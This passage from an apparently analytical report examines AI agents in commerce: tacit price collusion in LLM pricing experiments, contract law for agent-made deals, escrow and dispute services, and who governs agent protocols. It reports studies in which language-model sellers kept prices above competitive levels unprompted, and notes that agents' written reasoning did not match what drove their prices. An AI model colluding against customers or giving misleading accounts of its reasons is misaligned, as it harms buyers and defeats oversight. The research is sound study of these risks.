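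If all four sellers charge 2.05, one that cuts its price to 1.50 takes customers from the rest and earns 0.34 that round, a gain of 0.14. But if the other three respond by returning to the competitive price for good, it earns 0.08 instead of 0.20 in every later round, and by the second of those rounds it has lost more than it gained. A seller that expects this response keeps charging 2.05, even if the sellers have promised each other nothing.

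The seller's patience matters. Let *C* be the profit per round at the high price, *U* the profit in the round of undercutting, and *N* the profit at the competitive price. Let *d* be how much a seller values the next round's profit as a fraction of this round's. Undercutting doesn't pay when:

*d* ≥ (*U* − *C*) / (*U* − *N*)

The threshold here is 0.14 / 0.26, or about 0.54. A seller that resets its price every day would be tempted to undercut its rivals only if it valued tomorrow's income at barely half of today's. Economists call this restraint tacit collusion. People can do it too, but it is harder when they can't watch their rivals closely or respond quickly, and software can do both.

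Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, showed that agents built on language models would set prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds and could communicate only through those prices. Each saw the last 100 rounds and could leave itself notes. Prices were above the competitive level under both sets of instructions tested, with 21 runs each. Profits were close to those of a monopoly when the instructions repeated the importance of long-run profit, and smaller when they mentioned that lower prices usually sell more.

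Fish and colleagues then tested whether the agents' notes affected the agents' behavior. They reset runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, after which the agent set substantially higher prices. In an August 2026 revision, they report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

Lee's agents, however, didn't follow the textbook logic closely. Once prices had settled, Gemini and Claude cut their own prices after only about a fifth of new undercuts, so a rival could usually have undercut them without retaliation. High prices in these markets may be due more to agents that stop changing their prices than to any threat of punishment.

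### How easily agents' collusion breaks

Many early experiments used two identical sellers, but real markets are more varied. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested different combinations of sellers, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two patient agents, told to maximise long-term profit, raised prices 22% above the competitive level. The increase was 10% when one of the two maximised only short-term profit, and 7% when one had less data on its rival's past prices. With three patient sellers it was 36%, but it fell to 11% with four and 3% with five. Pairing a large model with a smaller one made almost no difference, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

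Lee's own experiment, from October 2026, put four sellers in each market and used the cheapest current model from each of four developers. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The agents could see all four sellers' prices for the last 20 rounds but couldn't send messages. The table shows the four markets in which all sellers used the same model and the one in which each seller used a different model. In the second column of figures, 0% means competitive profits and 100% means monopoly profits. The last column covers each model's notes in every market it took part in.

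| Sellers | Average price | Share of possible monopoly gain | Rounds with a note mentioning collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 20.8% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 23.2% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 33.9% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0.1% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | — |

The GPT sellers earned less than competing sellers would have, because their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying.

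Mixing models didn't reliably bring prices down. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude sellers captured 92% of the possible gain, more than markets with either model alone. Profits were close to competitive in the market with one seller of each, but Lee's evidence that mixing caused this weakens after a correction for testing seven mixtures. Keppo and colleagues suggest that sellers with different models will compete harder, but that would depend on which models they use.

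Prices also depend on how a company sets up its agent. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using language models to sell identical goods. When each agent chose one price per round using a full history that included its rival's prices, prices stayed high. When two agents instead chose probabilities for a range of prices every 25 rounds, using a summary of past results, they moved towards the competitive price. A regulator who examined only the model and its instructions could miss these differences in setup.

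In most of these experiments, only the sellers are agents, and a formula decides how much customers buy. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) put agents on both sides, with five buyers and five sellers who could send messages before each of 30 rounds. Here too, sellers running different models were not always less prone to collude than sellers running the same one. Buyers' agents could in principle make collusion harder by checking every seller each time and switching to save a fraction of a cent. But agents that take the first acceptable offer would make it easier, because a seller that cut its price would win few extra customers.

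### A readable market that still overcharges

An investigator who could read every price in one of Lee's markets, along with the agents' instructions and all their notes, might still not be able to tell whether the agents had colluded. That is far more evidence than anyone would get from a human cartel.

An investigator who searched the agents' notes for talk of collusion would suspect DeepSeek's agents the most and GPT's almost not at all. Yet in the markets with identical sellers, customers paid the least to DeepSeek's agents and the most to GPT's. The notes are a poor guide partly because an agent may mention collusion to predict what a rival will do, and partly because the reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its price. In four of the 20 Gemini markets, the price stuck at 3.00 and each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, but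 the agents' notes described this as a stable, cooperative outcome.

A careful investigator would instead compare prices with the competitive level. Lee can do that because he wrote the formula for demand and knows what each unit costs. In a real market the investigator would have to estimate both, and the sellers could blame high prices on high costs. Fish and colleagues point out that a merchant who asks ChatGPT whether it would collude gets a reassuring answer, so several merchants could overcharge in good faith. Competition law usually looks for an agreement, and in that case there may be none to challenge.

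This market meets the first condition for being legible and arguably the second, since an economist could explain what happened. It fails mainly on the third, because customers can see the price and dislike it but have no decision to appeal, and nobody has obviously broken a rule.

Public prices may even contribute to collusion, because rival sellers' agents can read them too. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, prices fell when one seller had less data about the other. A marketplace could send full records to a regulator at once while showing sellers less of them, or showing them later. That would make collusion harder, but it would also leave outsiders with less information for comparing offers. Collusion may get worse if sellers also talk privately. Fish and colleagues cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which agents had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

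### Open dealing or a company's own system

How much outsiders can see will depend on who runs the channel. In one possible future, any customer's agent can contact any business's agent, much as any browser can open any website. Platforms such as Amazon would then lose some of their power, because an agent could compare sellers directly and easily leave a platform. Such an open system would need shared standards and a way to find honest sellers among millions.

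In the other future, the company that supplies the assistant also decides which sellers the assistant may deal with. Such closed systems, which people in the industry call walled gardens, have advantages because the company can remove fraudulent sellers, pay for an agent's mistakes and settle complaints. But it can also charge sellers for a better position and keep customers from taking their history elsewhere. The "bowling-shoe" agents that Shahidi and colleagues describe belong in this future.

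Project Deal was closed in this sense. Anthropic supplied the agents on both sides, decided when each could act and chose who got the better model. Magentic Marketplace was designed to be open because any agent could contact any other, but every customer's agent still depended on one search system. The quality of that search did more for customers than most differences between the leading models. Whoever decides which few businesses an agent sees first may therefore still be a gatekeeper in an open market.

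If closed systems become dominant, dealings would move from public venues to a company's private system, and the agents would have no institutions of their own. A company that sets the ranking, hears complaints and expels sellers has taken over some of the work of markets and courts, as the marketplace in the tribunal example did. This fits premise 4 just as well as an independent agent economy would. It is more likely to be reversible, though, because a court can reach a company's owners, offices and bank accounts.

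### Half of US share trading happens off the exchanges

Share trading shows that a public venue can lose business without losing its influence, whereas under displacement it could lose most of both together. A stock exchange displays offers to buy and sell and matches them under published rules, but brokers can also trade elsewhere. Firms called wholesalers fill many small investors' orders directly, and private venues called dark pools match orders without displaying them first.

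These off-exchange venues handled 50.1% of US share volume in July 2026, according to *Market Metrics That Matter* (2026), a briefing from the exchange operator Cboe. Rosenblatt's *US Securities Volumes* puts their share at 50.61% for 2025, the first year in which they had a majority. Dark pools accounted for 17.74% of all trading that year, according to Rosenblatt's *Let There Be Light*, and most of the other off-exchange trading was wholesaling. *Year in Review* (2026), from the exchange operator MEMX, puts wholesalers' share at 32%. However, *Liquidity Landscape (US edition)* (2026), from the trading firm Liquidnet, describes activity moving back to exchanges earlier in 2026, and its figures for off-exchange trading add up to about 48%.

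Yet most of these trades are based on exchange prices. Suppose the best public offers for a share are $10.00 from a buyer and $10.02 from a seller. A wholesaler may sell to a small investor at $10.02 or a little less, and a dark pool may match two large investors at the midpoint of $10.01. If both public offers rise by ten cents, these private prices rise too. In February 2026, 35.95% of off-exchange volume traded at the best public bid or offer and another 21.51% at the midpoint, according to Rosenblatt.

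This is the same test as doubling the tribunal's awards and seeing how the marketplaces respond. The exchanges have lost half the trading but still largely determine the price, so they resemble the tribunal whose awards the marketplaces copied. Counting trades would greatly overstate how much the exchanges have been displaced.

Those who post offers on an exchange set the price that everyone uses, but much of the business goes to firms that copy that price. If too few people posted offers, the public price would get worse, and so would the price in every private trade based on it.

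Research on whether this happens is mixed. In a 2014 model, the economist Haoxiang Zhu found that dark pools could make exchange prices more informative. Traders with good information tend to want the same side of a trade, so they struggle to find a match in a dark pool and go to the exchange instead. In a 2015 study of Australian shares, Carole Comerton-Forde and Tālis Putniņš found that dark trading made prices less informative only when there was a lot of it.

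Recent US evidence is inconclusive. Liquidnet reports that exchanges had 32% fewer shares on offer in April 2026 than in January 2025, and that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices remained wide. But it also attributes uncertainty to oil prices, the conflict with Iran and central bank policy, and off-exchange trading had been falling at the time.

Agents trading through their own channels would find it harder to borrow a price in this way. One share in a company is as good as another, and US brokers must promptly report their off-exchange trades to the public record. Port data, however, varies in age, coverage and accuracy, and no exchange sets a price for it. If agents made thousands of private deals for such data and nobody published the terms, a newcomer would have to ask each supplier's agent for a quote and could not know what other customers paid.

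## Contracts and disputes between agents

A buyer can pay a fair price for port data and still receive bad data. The fruit importer would normally complain to the supplier, and could sue if that failed. Agents have private substitutes for a lawsuit, such as holding the money until delivery or asking paid jurors to decide. Under premise 4, courts would keep their rules, but arrangements like these would resolve most disputes.

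How far agents could bypass courts depends on which parts of a court's work their own arrangements replace. A judge finds the facts, such as whether twelve ships were waiting at Marseille, then applies a rule to decide whether the fault entitles the importer to compensation, and how much. If the supplier won't pay, court officers can take the money from its bank account, even if the supplier never agreed to the hearing. Because the ruling is public, other buyers and sellers can use it to predict how their own disputes would end. A program that holds a deposit can pay it out faster than any court officer, but it can't establish how many ships were waiting or set a precedent.

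### When a bargain between agents binds people

Nobody can sue software, so a court can enforce a deal between two agents only if it binds the people or companies they act for. In the United States it usually does. Every state except New York has adopted the main statute, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, that state's version of the key provision, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms.

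The Act's drafters regarded such an agent as a tool. The company that programs and uses it supplies the intention a contract needs, so the importer can't get out of a purchase by showing that none of its staff had read the terms. The drafters also thought that software might one day learn and act autonomously, and expected courts to adapt the definition if it did.

Two other provisions matter more once people stop reading their messages. A message counts as received when it reaches the system the recipient uses for such messages, even if no individual knows it has arrived. If a supplier's agent sends the importer's agent notice of a deadline, the importer has received it. But a company can't enforce a record against the other side if it prevented them from storing or printing it. A supplier therefore has a reason to send its terms in a form that somebody can look up later, which counts a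 little against premise 3.

Other countries can use a newer text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations commission on trade law adopted in July 2024 and later published (UNCITRAL, 2025). It binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under the Model Law, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it or because its terms are in computer code. The law attributes an agent's action to the person who uses the agent for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. To identify that person, a court could ask who deployed the agent, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

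The parties can replace this default with their own procedure, including one set by the rules of a platform they have both joined. A marketplace operator could therefore write the terms that determine which party an action is attributed to. A company can't avoid its other legal duties just because it used an automated system.

### When an agent makes a mistake

The best-known dispute over a trade between programs comes from Singapore. In 2017 a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine left it with few offers, and a program run by the trading company B2C2 sold one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, and Singapore's courts held in 2019 and 2020 that Quoine had broken its contract. Quoine might have won under the law of mistake if B2C2 had known the other side was trading by mistake. Since only programs were trading,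 the judges asked what B2C2's programmer had known when he wrote the software.

A platform resolved a dispute between programs in its own way and a court overruled it, which is evidence against premise 4. But the judges' method suits programs that follow fixed rules. Nobody writes a rule for each price that a language model offers, so its developer's knowledge may be little help in judging a particular deal. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to judge the state of mind behind an automated action, but left the question to judges.

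Courts have also held companies responsible for their software. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) covers a 2024 decision in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* points out that Quoine and Air Canada both argued unsuccessfully that the software was more than a tool, but for opposite reasons. Quoine wanted the program's knowledge to count as its user's, while Air Canada wanted to escape liability.

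An agent may also do something its principal never allowed. Lawyers distinguish a human agent's actual authority, which is what the principal has permitted, from apparent authority, which is what the principal has led others to believe is permitted. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this distinction to a customer-service chatbot that gave a customer an invalid discount code. The business cancelled the order and refunded the deposit, so nobody had to decide whether the customer could have insisted on the discount.

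Suppose the importer caps its agent's spending at $5,000, but the agent agrees to pay $50,000 for a dataset. If the seller knew of the cap, it could hardly claim to have been misled. But an importer has good reason to hide the cap while bargaining, and a seller that doesn't know of it can more easily argue that the purchase looked authorised.

Under an optional article in the Model Law, the seller couldn't rely on the purchase if the importer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the importer didn't expect it. The article would probably cover a price ten times the usual one, but not a price 10% too high. The parties can agree to exclude the article, so a marketplace's standard terms might remove it.

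The US Act's special rule for mistakes protects only a person who makes an error while dealing with someone else's agent. An importer whose own agent makes a mistake has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. Even a person the rule covers must return what she received and must not have benefited from it, which is hard if she received information and has already read it.

In August 2026, a US appeals court lifted a temporary ban on Perplexity's AI assistant, which shops on Amazon for its users. On the evidence so far, the judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, as National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains. The result depended on how Perplexity had built the assistant. The case is about computer-access law, so it doesn't establish who is bound by a purchase an agent makes.

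Businesses can reduce the uncertainty by agreeing on the answers beforehand. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for this purpose, although the European Law Institute had not approved them when they appeared in May.

### Signing away the right to sue

Most private judges get their power from a contract, so a court may first have to decide whether the parties agreed to use them. That can depend on the design of a screen, as two US decisions from 2026 show. In February, a federal court in Indiana sent a scam victim's claim against a Bitcoin kiosk operator to arbitration because he had accepted the terms on the machine, Proskauer reports. In October, a federal judge in California refused to send a customer's claim against xAI to arbitration because the notice of the company's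 terms on its sign-up page was not conspicuous enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026).

People made both of those agreements themselves. An agent can read every word of a contract in a second, so a supplier might argue that every term is conspicuous to it. The importer could reply that it asked for port data and never authorised its agent to give up a right to sue. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* describes the issue as when an earlier delegation, combined with the agent's later actions, amounts to the principal's assent. If judges require agents to have clear permission to accept such terms, private judging will spread more slowly.

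### Escrow, staked jurors, chargebacks and mandates

In an escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the seller delivers. Between agents it could work like this:

1. The two agents sign terms that define delivery and set a deadline for complaints.
2. The buyer's agent sends the price to the escrow, which may be a company's account or a smart contract.
3. The seller's agent delivers.
4. A person or program compares the delivery with the terms.
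5. If the delivery passes and nobody complains in time, the seller gets the money. If it fails, the money goes back to the buyer.

When the parties need someone to judge the quality of the work, they can use jurors who risk a deposit. Kleros, a service that has run on blockchains since 2018, draws jurors at random from people who have deposited its tokens, and a larger deposit raises the chance of selection. The jurors read the evidence and vote, and a smart contract pays the winning party. Jurors who voted with the majority earn a fee, while the others lose part of their deposit. A losing party can pay for an appeal to a larger jury.

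This rewards jurors for agreeing with one another, even when the majority is wrong. Suppose a juror gains $5 by voting with the majority and loses $10 by voting against it. She thinks there is a 70% chance that the others will skim the evidence and side with the seller. On average, a vote for the seller gains her 0.7 × $5 − 0.3 × $10 = $0.50, and a vote for the buyer loses her $5.50. She therefore has a financial reason to vote for the seller even if she has found a fault in the data. The system works best when the truth is easy to see, because each juror then expects the others to see it too.

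Card payments have a different protection, the chargeback. A customer tells her bank that the goods never arrived or weren't as described. If the complaint fits one of the card network's categories, the bank can reclaim the money from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant. The merchant can respond with evidence such as a delivery record, and if the two banks still disagree, the network decides. An x402 transfer has no such process, so the buyer needs a separate escrow or a seller willing to refund the money.

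A signed AP2 mandate can serve as evidence in any of these procedures. It might prove that the importer allowed a purchase, or that the agent went beyond its instructions.

| Arrangement | Finding of fact | Rule it applies | Enforcement | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | Tests that the parties wrote in advance | The release conditions | Only against the money it holds | None |
| Staked jurors | Jurors read what the parties submit | The contract or a published policy | Only against the money held | Votes are public, but later juries can ignore them |
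| Chargeback | Banks compare documents | The card network's rules | Through the merchant's bank | None |
| Signed mandate | Proof of what the principal authorised | None | None | None |
| Court | Witnesses, documents and experts | Contract and public law | Against any property it can reach | Public rulings, which can bind lower courts |

### The Agentic Risk Standard

Escrow protects a buyer's fee, but some jobs require an agent to handle much more money than the fee. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS) to cover both. ARS adds insurance and claims to a payment that a protocol such as AP2 has already authorised. The paper tests the design in a simulation. Three of the seven researchers work at t54.ai and Virtuals, which have an interest in agent payments.

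In their example, a man called Andy asks his assistant to have $10 exchanged for Canadian dollars by another company's agent. The job goes through these steps:

1. The agents negotiate a fee of $2 and sign the terms. Every later step refers to a code calculated from those terms, so neither side can substitute a different version.
2. Andy's assistant puts the $2 in escrow.
3. An underwriter, which plays the part of an insurer, offers to cover the $10 for a premium of $0.20 if the company's agent puts up $1 as collateral.
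4. Andy approves the premium himself, and the company's agent deposits the $1.
5. The $10 goes to the company's agent, which makes the exchange and submits the bank's receipt.
6. An evaluator compares the receipt with the terms. If the job passes, the company gets its $2. If it fails, Andy gets the $2 back and can claim a loss that the policy covers, up to its limit.

If the agent refuses to put up collateral or the underwriter rejects the job, the job can go ahead only if Andy signs a statement accepting the whole risk. If the job is insured, the assistant and either Andy or the underwriter must approve the release of the $10. A person therefore has to decide on the insurance but may not have to approve the payment.

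The premium also contains information. If a failure costs the full $10 and the underwriter keeps the $1 collateral, it loses $9. It breaks even, before its own costs, when the chance of failure *p* satisfies:

*p* × $9 = $0.20

This gives a *p* of about 2.2%, or one failure in 45 jobs. An agent choosing between strangers could learn more from this price than from the reviews on ERC-8004, because an underwriter that misjudges the risk loses its own money.

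Hua and colleagues claim that ARS turns unpredictable work into "deterministic settlement outcomes". That is true only once the evaluator has decided whether the work was good enough. This is easy to check for a currency exchange with a bank receipt, but not for a market report. The payout rules are fixed, so the software will move the money just as reliably after a wrong decision.

### Services in use

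Kleros has decided more than a thousand cases since it opened in 2018, which is a small caseload for that period. Many of the cases concerned entries in online registries, such as whether a profile belonged to a real person. A Kleros decision can depend on a state court for enforcement. In 2021 a court in Mexico ordered enforcement of an arbitrator's award in a rent dispute, after the arbitrator had adopted the Kleros jurors' decision.

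The American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes argued entirely through documents. The system analyses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs. This automates work within an existing institution. The human review matters because, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, agents still struggle in fields such as law, since checking their work takes a qualified practitioner.

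In February 2026, an AI agent posted an "Agent Escrow Protocol" on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but there is no sign that anyone has used it. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that posts on Moltbook depend largely on the instructions and recent text in each agent's input. A proposal there is therefore weak evidence that agents are building a court system.

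### A flawed dataset

Suppose the importer's agent puts $5,000 in escrow to buy ten years of daily port records from a stranger. The terms require a row for every day with a valid time stamp, and give the buyer 48 hours to object. The file passes an automatic check, the importer's agent raises no objection, and the escrow pays the seller. Three months later, an analyst at the importer notices that the figures for 2022 are identical to those for 2021. The seller's agent had no records for 2022, so it copied the previous year's.

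| Mechanism | Question it decides | Result | Who has to notice the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mandate | Did the importer authorise the purchase? | Yes | Nobody, since it doesn't cover quality |
| Escrow | Does every day have a valid row? | Yes, so the seller gets $5,000 | Whoever writes the tests, before the sale |
| ARS | Does the file meet the agreed criteria? | The same, if the evaluator uses the same tests | The evaluator, before payment |
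| Staked jurors | Did the seller deliver what it promised? | Probably a refund, if the terms provide for jurors | The importer's agent, within 48 hours |
| Chargeback | Were the goods as described? | Possibly a refund, if the importer paid by card | The importer's staff, usually within about four months |
| Court | Did the seller break the contract or commit fraud? | Possibly a refund and further compensation | The importer's staff, usually within a few years |

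ARS adds little here because it classifies a purchase like this as a "fee-only" task, in which the buyer risks only the price. Such tasks get escrow but no underwriter. A better test would have caught the copied year, but someone would have had to think of it before the sale.

A court could reopen nearly all of this. The payment shows only that the file passed the agreed tests, not that the records were real. If the importer had rented $20,000 of cold storage because of the invented queues, a judge could consider that loss too, even though the escrow never held more than $5,000. But if the terms sent disputes to arbitration, a US court would usually hold the importer to them, and could set aside the award only on narrow grounds such as fraud or bias.

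The importer would still have to find the seller, which it may know only by an Agent Card and a wallet address. It would also need the agents' messages, and Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting To Act Inside The Transaction* lists proof of what happened inside an AI system among the unsolved problems of such purchases. If the seller quietly refunds the $5,000, other customers who bought the same file will learn nothing, whereas a public judgment might have warned them.

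### Diamond dealers who stayed out of court

Merchants resolved disputes privately long before they had software. In *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described how New York's Diamond Dealers Club required anyone who joined to agree to take disputes with other members to its arbitrators. The club could punish a member who went to court instead.

The arbitrators were dealers who knew what a stone should be worth. They could act faster than a court and consider trade customs. If the loser didn't pay, the club displayed his name and told diamond exchanges in other countries, which could end his career. Many dealers belonged to the same Orthodox Jewish community, so a cheat also risked his standing among relatives and neighbours.

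New York's courts would still enforce an award against a member who refused to pay, and they could set one aside on limited grounds. But members complied mainly because they feared losing their reputations, and the arbitrators didn't have to copy the damages a judge would have awarded. If the courts had doubled those damages, awards inside the club would probably have changed little. By the test from the tribunal example, the club had largely displaced the courts for disputes between its members, which supports premise 4.

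Outsiders lost the information that lawsuits would have produced. The arbitrators gave no written reasons, and the club kept a decision secret as long as the loser paid. A jeweller who wasn't a member couldn't find out that a dealer had sold flawed stones, and judges had few chances to develop the law on diamond sales.

The club's methods depended on dealers not being able to return easily under a new identity. An anonymous agent can do this, so an agent marketplace would have to rely on vetting or deposits instead. Whoever did the vetting or held the deposits would have power over the traders, as the club did.

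### Disputes on eBay

eBay made private judgment work among strangers. A buyer who had a problem chose its type from a list, and software suggested solutions and carried offers between the two sides. If they couldn't agree, eBay decided. Colin Rule, who led the design of the system, put its caseload at more than 60 million disputes a year and said that software resolved about 90% of them without eBay's staff.

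The system worked because sellers depended on eBay. It could remove their listings, and for many years it owned PayPal, which handled their money, so it seldom needed a court to collect a refund. Rule also reported that buyers traded more after filing a dispute, even if they lost, unless the process took weeks. This fits premise 2, since speed seems to have mattered to buyers more than winning, though those who filed disputes might have traded more anyway.

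Most eBay disputes, like the importer's $90 refund, were too small to take to court. eBay is therefore much weaker evidence for premise 4 than the diamond club, even though it handled far more disputes.

Unlike a court, eBay didn't publish its decisions, so outsiders such as consumer groups couldn't use them to check whether the company favoured its biggest sellers. Users also had little say over the rules. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback about buyers, and sellers who objected could complain or leave.

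On premise 5, though, courts could still intervene. In 2002, customers sued PayPal for freezing their accounts. A federal judge in California found the arbitration clause in PayPal's terms unfair and refused to enforce it, so the customers could continue their case in court. Courts might not be able to reach an anonymous operator of an agent marketplace as they could PayPal, a known company.

### Cheaper lawsuits

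The tribunal example was based on the assumption that a small claim costs more to bring than it is worth. AI may make such claims worth bringing in courts as well as in marketplaces. SUD.UA's *AI Wins a Court Case for the First Time*, relaying a report in the Telegraph, describes a freelancer in London who won a dispute over £7,000 using documents prepared by Garfield AI. Garfield AI is a regulated law firm built around a chatbot. It charges £2 for a letter demanding payment and £50 for a claim form, and takes cases worth up to £10,000.

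She still needed a barrister for the three-hour hearing, and one successful case can't show how often such claims succeed. But if suing becomes this cheap, a marketplace that ignores the law will face more customers willing to go to court, and its own decisions will have to follow the law more closely. The importer could afford to pursue its $5,000 this way, provided it knew whom to sue.

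## Who makes the rules agents follow among themselves

The marketplace that refunded the importer $90 applied a rule about stale data that somebody had already written. Rule-making means deciding what people or their agents may do in future cases. A legislature does this by public vote.

Agents can also get their rules from standards bodies that write protocols, from conventions that arise as agents adapt to one another, and from public authorities, which may move their own procedures into an agent channel. Premise 4 holds for legislatures only if agents use these rules to settle questions that legislatures now decide, and keep following them even when a legislature decides differently.

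### Who has a vote on the protocols

The x402 Foundation opened under the Linux Foundation in July 2026 with 40 members, and it raises and spends money to support the protocol. The Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation Directed Fund Participation Agreement* contains its charter. A company can have its own board seat if it pays $200,000 a year as a Premier member and shows a substantial investment in x402, such as two full-time technical staff. The charter allows up to 20 Premier members, unless the board raises the limit. General members pay $25,000 to $75,000 a year, depending on their size, and share a single representative. Non-profits and government bodies can join for free as associates but have no vote.

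At the launch, the Linux Foundation (2026) listed 17 Premier members, 18 General members and 5 associates. The board has 18 votes, one for each Premier member and one shared by the General members. Seven of the Premier members are cryptocurrency companies and foundations such as Coinbase and Circle, seven are payment and shopping companies such as Visa and Shopify, and the other three are Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Google. No consumer group or government was among the 40, and all five associates came from the blockchain industry. By late August, the list also included PPPA, an organisation that promotes public-private partnerships, as a non-voting associate.

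A fruit importer with 60 employees could join for $30,000 a year, including the Linux Foundation membership that the charter requires. It would share one of 18 votes with all the other General members. The board chooses their representative from a list of nominees, and a General member can nominate someone only if it has made at least three technical contributions in the previous six months, so an importer that just buys data over x402 could probably never nominate anyone.

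Only the representatives, invited guests and Linux Foundation staff can attend board meetings, unless the board decides otherwise. At least half of the representatives must attend, and a simple majority of those present decides, so five votes could be enough if nine came. Changing the charter requires a two-thirds vote of the whole board and the Linux Foundation's approval. The charter has no procedure for outsiders to object to a decision.

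However, the charter denies the board any power over technical decisions about the protocol. Those belong to a separate project with its own charter. The Linux Foundation's *The x402 Foundation* describes the arrangement as "led by the industry, for the industry", with technical work open to all contributors. The board can still influence that work, because it controls the budget, publishes priorities and can set up tests of whether a product conforms to x402.

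The Agentic AI Foundation has overseen the Model Context Protocol since the foundation launched and, as Axios reported, took in A2A in August 2026. The foundation has a similar structure, with eight founding Platinum members that each have a guaranteed board seat and full voting rights. It lists that tier as no longer available. The foundation says a committee with one person from each of the eight reviews proposals for new projects. Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Google are among the eight, so each has a seat on both boards.

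| | x402 Foundation | Agentic AI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols | x402 | Model Context Protocol, and A2A since August 2026 |
| Yearly price of a guaranteed board seat | $200,000 | $350,000 |
| Guaranteed seats | Up to 20, with 17 filled at launch | 8, all filled |
| Votes for associate members | None | None |
| Who changes a protocol | A separate technical project | Each protocol's own project |

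### A default that decides who loses money

Some technical decisions determine who bears a loss. bankofai's *x402*, a software kit for the protocol, calls the payment method "pay-before-response". Because the buyer pays first, a buyer whose data never arrive bears the loss unless the seller agrees to a refund.

In 1974, the US Congress passed a law that lets credit card customers dispute charges for goods that never arrived. The card company has to investigate before it collects the money.

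Suppose that 3% of the importer's 500 daily requests return nothing useful. At two cents per request, the importer loses 30 cents a day, or about $110 a year. If 10,000 buyers each lose that much, sellers keep about $1.1 million a year because the protocol requires payment before delivery. The protocol's designers can set that rule without the vote a legislature would need to move this much money from buyers to sellers.

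This default is much weaker than a law, though. Two parties can agree to use escrow instead. Anyone can also copy the open-source code and change it, as bankofai did when it added its own way of paying on the TRON blockchain, whereas people can't escape a statute by writing their own version. But a changed protocol is only useful if other people adopt it. A buyer whose software requires delivery before payment can't do business with sellers whose software requires payment before delivery, and if most sellers use the original version, the buyer will probably have to use it too.

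### How agents settle on a convention

A rule can also spread without anybody writing it. People or agents follow a convention, such as driving on a particular side of the road, because they expect others to follow it. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested whether language models could develop a convention without a leader.

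Researchers ran groups of 24 to 200 agents. In each round, two agents were paired at random and each chose a name, often from a list of ten letters. They earned points if their names matched and lost points if they didn't, then saw each other's choice. Each agent had a record of only its own last few meetings and wasn't told that it belonged to a group. At first, two agents choosing at random from ten letters would match about one time in ten. After repeated meetings, nearly all the agents in a group used the same name.

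Some names won much more often than others, even though agents tested alone had shown no preference for them. The bias came from how agents reacted to their early successes and failures. Anyone who approves agents for a marketplace therefore couldn't tell from testing them one at a time which convention a thousand of them would adopt.

The researchers also added agents that always used a different name. If there were enough of these, the whole group switched to it. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a share *c* of the agents always uses the new name, and every other agent copies whichever name most of its last five partners used. If a share *x* of all agents uses the new name in one round, the share in the next is:

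*x*′ = *c* + (1 − *c*) × [10*x*³(1 − *x*)² + 5*x*⁴(1 − *x*) + *x*⁵]

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least three of an agent's five partners used the new name. If 15% of the agents are committed to the new name, its use levels off at about 20%. If 20% are committed, its use keeps growing until everyone has switched. In the experiments, the number of committed agents needed varied widely between models and between names. A company that runs a large share of the agents in a market might therefore be able to choose a convention for all of them.

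The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama model, which are now old, and newer models may react differently. Its main limit as evidence about legislatures is that every agent in the game gains by agreeing, whereas many laws exist because somebody gains by breaking them. Agents could easily settle on "MRS 3600 2" as a way to ask for port data, since both sides save money. But they have no similar reason to agree that suppliers must refund stale data, because a supplier that ignores the rule keeps the money. Such a rule needs somebody to punish suppliers that break it.

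### What agents discussed on Moltbook

Agents on an open network might develop rules of their own. Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and offers a large sample of what they write. Dube and colleagues collected 361,605 posts and 2,828,465 comments by 47,379 agents in its 100 largest communities over 23 days.

After spam and other posts with little content were removed, 28% of the English posts were about science and technology and 23% were about economics and finance. Governance and moderation accounted for 11% of posts and 15% of comments, but more than four fifths of this material did not clearly refer to either agents or people. So the agents wrote about rules fairly often, but seldom about rules for themselves. In a closer reading of 300 posts, about 120 contained promotion or attempts to build a following, and 103 were about the agent's own work.

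About 56% of the English comments were greetings, advertising or stock replies that added nothing to the post. The paper gives 62.3% for all comments, but this seems to be a mistake, because it includes 408,466 comments that have no topic. That is exactly the number of comments in other languages, and the researchers had assigned topics only to English ones.

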